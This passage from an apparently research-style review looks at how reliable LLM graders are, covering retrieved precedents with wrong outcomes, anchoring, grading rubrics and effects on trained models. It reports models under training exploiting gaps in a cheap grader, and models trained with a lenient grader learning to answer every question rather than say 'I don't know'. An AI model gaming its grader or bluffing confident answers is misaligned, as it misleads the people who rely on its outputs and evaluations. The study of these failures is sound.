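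Any store of past decisions will contain some wrong ones, and these can sway some models. Yao and colleagues built a store of 780 cases and used a keyword search to pick three for each request. When they reversed every recorded outcome in the store, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the wrong outcomes. It still moved 15.6 points after they removed the cases written for that request. They detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

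Reversing every outcome is an extreme test. Suppose instead that 10 percent of stored decisions are wrong. If the mistakes are scattered at random, at least two of the three retrieved cases will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If similar cases contain the same mistake, all three may be wrong together for up to 10 percent of requests. A search for similar cases tends to retrieve these clusters, so persistent errors are more dangerous than random ones here too. If the system also stores its new decisions, it adds more wrong cases to the cluster.

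Warning the model about bad records only partly helps. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should base its decision on the written criteria lowered the effect of the recorded outcomes from 39.0 to 21.8 points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions at all lowered the effect to 29.1 points.

Showing a model past cases can lower its agreement with people, even when the cases are labelled correctly. Three people who had not helped to write the cases agreed on an answer for 39 of the requests. GPT-6.1 Sol matched their answer in 94.9 percent of its decisions when it saw no past cases. Adding correctly labelled cases from the store lowered its agreement by 15.4 points and Opus's by 19.7 points. These requests were close calls, and the policy didn't directly settle most of them, so the drop doesn't clearly mean that the models' decisions became less correct.

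Chen and Zhang's system uses past cases differently, which may explain why its large gains seem to contradict this result. Its cases contained information that the written rules lacked, and a program counted their outcomes, so strong cases could not make the final decision stricter. In the refund test, the policy already stated the standard, and the model could draw its own lesson from the cases. A developer who wants the benefit of precedent may therefore do better to let the model choose the relevant cases and let ordinary code apply them, provided the stored outcomes are right.

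### Earlier scores for the same answer

A grader's input may also include an earlier score for the answer it is grading. This can happen when it regrades a revised answer, when one grader passes its results to another, or when a model checks its own work in several rounds. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that the new score shifts towards the earlier one. Psychologists call the same tendency in people anchoring.

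Anchoring makes scores look more reliable while making them less informative. Suppose two graders score an answer independently, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. The standard deviation is 1.41 points for the difference between their scores and 0.71 for the error of their average. If the second grader instead sees the first score and moves halfway towards it, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.71, so the graders look more consistent, but that of the average's error rises to 0.79. Repeated voting reduces noise less when one vote influences another, so a developer should hide earlier scores from the grader.

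### Models in the judges' experiments

Precedents from a real court carry more authority than a company's records. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to US federal judges. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

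Both precedents in that experiment were weak, so following one was not necessarily correct. A model that strongly follows a weak precedent will be consistent, but it may give the precedent more weight than it has under the law.

The car accident case is a better test of correctness because the applicable law was easier to identify. According to the University of Chicago Law School's account of Posner's lecture, some judges got it wrong even under the clear rule, while the AI models made no mistakes. The models were both consistent and correct, but their training data probably included a lot of text about this well-known question of law. They would not have that advantage when applying a developer's new, vaguely worded principle.

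Katz and Zamir found that precedents had little effect on three models, again including GPT-4o. The conflict may be due to differences between the cases. In the war crimes appeal, the precedent itself contained much of the relevant law, but a precedent adds less when the instructions already state a clear rule.

### Criteria written for one question

A grading scheme for a single exam question is more specific than a general principle, and it can make people more consistent. In a German mock exam in public law, a scheme narrowed the spread of examiners' grades from 5.25 to 2.94 points on an 18-point scale, according to Nagl (2026) in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers.

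Nagl concludes that such grading schemes improve model graders' agreement with human graders more than anything else does. When one German study gave a model grader both a scheme and a sample solution, the model's agreement with human graders rose from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, measured by a version of kappa that counts large differences more heavily. The public law figure comes from only 16 exam scripts, and the same additions lowered agreement for another model, GPT-5.1.

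Agreement between models can be misleading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that three examiners in the Thai bar exam study gave one disputed essay 1, 7 and 8 points. Three leading models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, nearly agreeing on a score that no examiner had given.

A good scheme also does not guarantee a correct result. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a grader had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis of an exam for an appeals board. It gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three because of fundamental legal errors. A list of criteria can give points for many small merits but include no way to mark a judgment as wrong overall.

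### Whether the trained model improves

The experiments described so far measure only the grader's verdicts. In training, the model being trained adapts to the grader, so a method that works on a fixed set of answers may fail as that model changes. A few studies from 2026 have measured the trained model.

The most direct test of worked examples is in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026). The researchers replaced an expert grader with a cheap one and showed it five of the expert's complete gradings to bring it closer to the expert. They tried this with two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two ways of presenting the examples. The examples were "largely ineffective". Some prompts produced close agreement with the expert at the start, but training exploited the remaining differences sooner than it did with a written list of criteria. Renewing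 the examples after the first round of training generally didn't restore the agreement.

This is probably because five examples cover only a few of the ways an answer can be good or bad. During training, the model writes answers unlike any of the examples, and the grader has to predict how the expert would have marked them. Courts have the same difficulty with new kinds of cases, but litigants don't try thousands of variations to find one that wins, as happens in training.

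Better criteria have had more success. *RubricArmor* (2026) introduced a method for generating lists of criteria, used them to train three small models, and measured each model on five scores. Its criteria gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. For the smallest model, a common estimate of how often people would prefer its answers was 55.8 percent higher than for the untrained model and 6.6 percent higher than with the next-best method, so most of the gain came from training with criteria at all rather than from how well they were written. A model grader also produces this estimate, so the improvement could partly reflect preferences that graders share.

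Other researchers change the criteria during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) clarifies ambiguous criteria after each stage without altering their core meaning, and gives more weight to criteria the model keeps failing. *CARE* (2026) compares new answers with reference answers that have similar scores. If a new answer is much worse than its score suggests, the method rewrites the faulty criterion or adds one that covers the trick that raised the score.

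Changing the rules halfway through marking an exam would be unfair. Nagl argues that examiners who correct a marking scheme should regrade every script they marked under the old version. Training with GRPO avoids this problem because it compares each answer only with others written for the same question at the same step. The grader applies the same version of the criteria to all of those answers, so a developer can give up consistency over time to correct a shared error.

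Leaving an error in place can do harm even when the grader is perfectly consistent. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a lenient grader accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained models' answers to factual questions, including many wrong ones. Models trained with this grader learned to answer every question, although they could have earned half a point by saying "I don't know".

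None of these training studies tested binding precedents or legal rules of interpretation. An experiment could test them by training several copies of a model with different graders, with and without a shared set of past cases, and having people check the results. If precedents made the copies more alike but no more accurate, they would have made the grading more consistent without making it more correct, as a single binding decision can do in a court.
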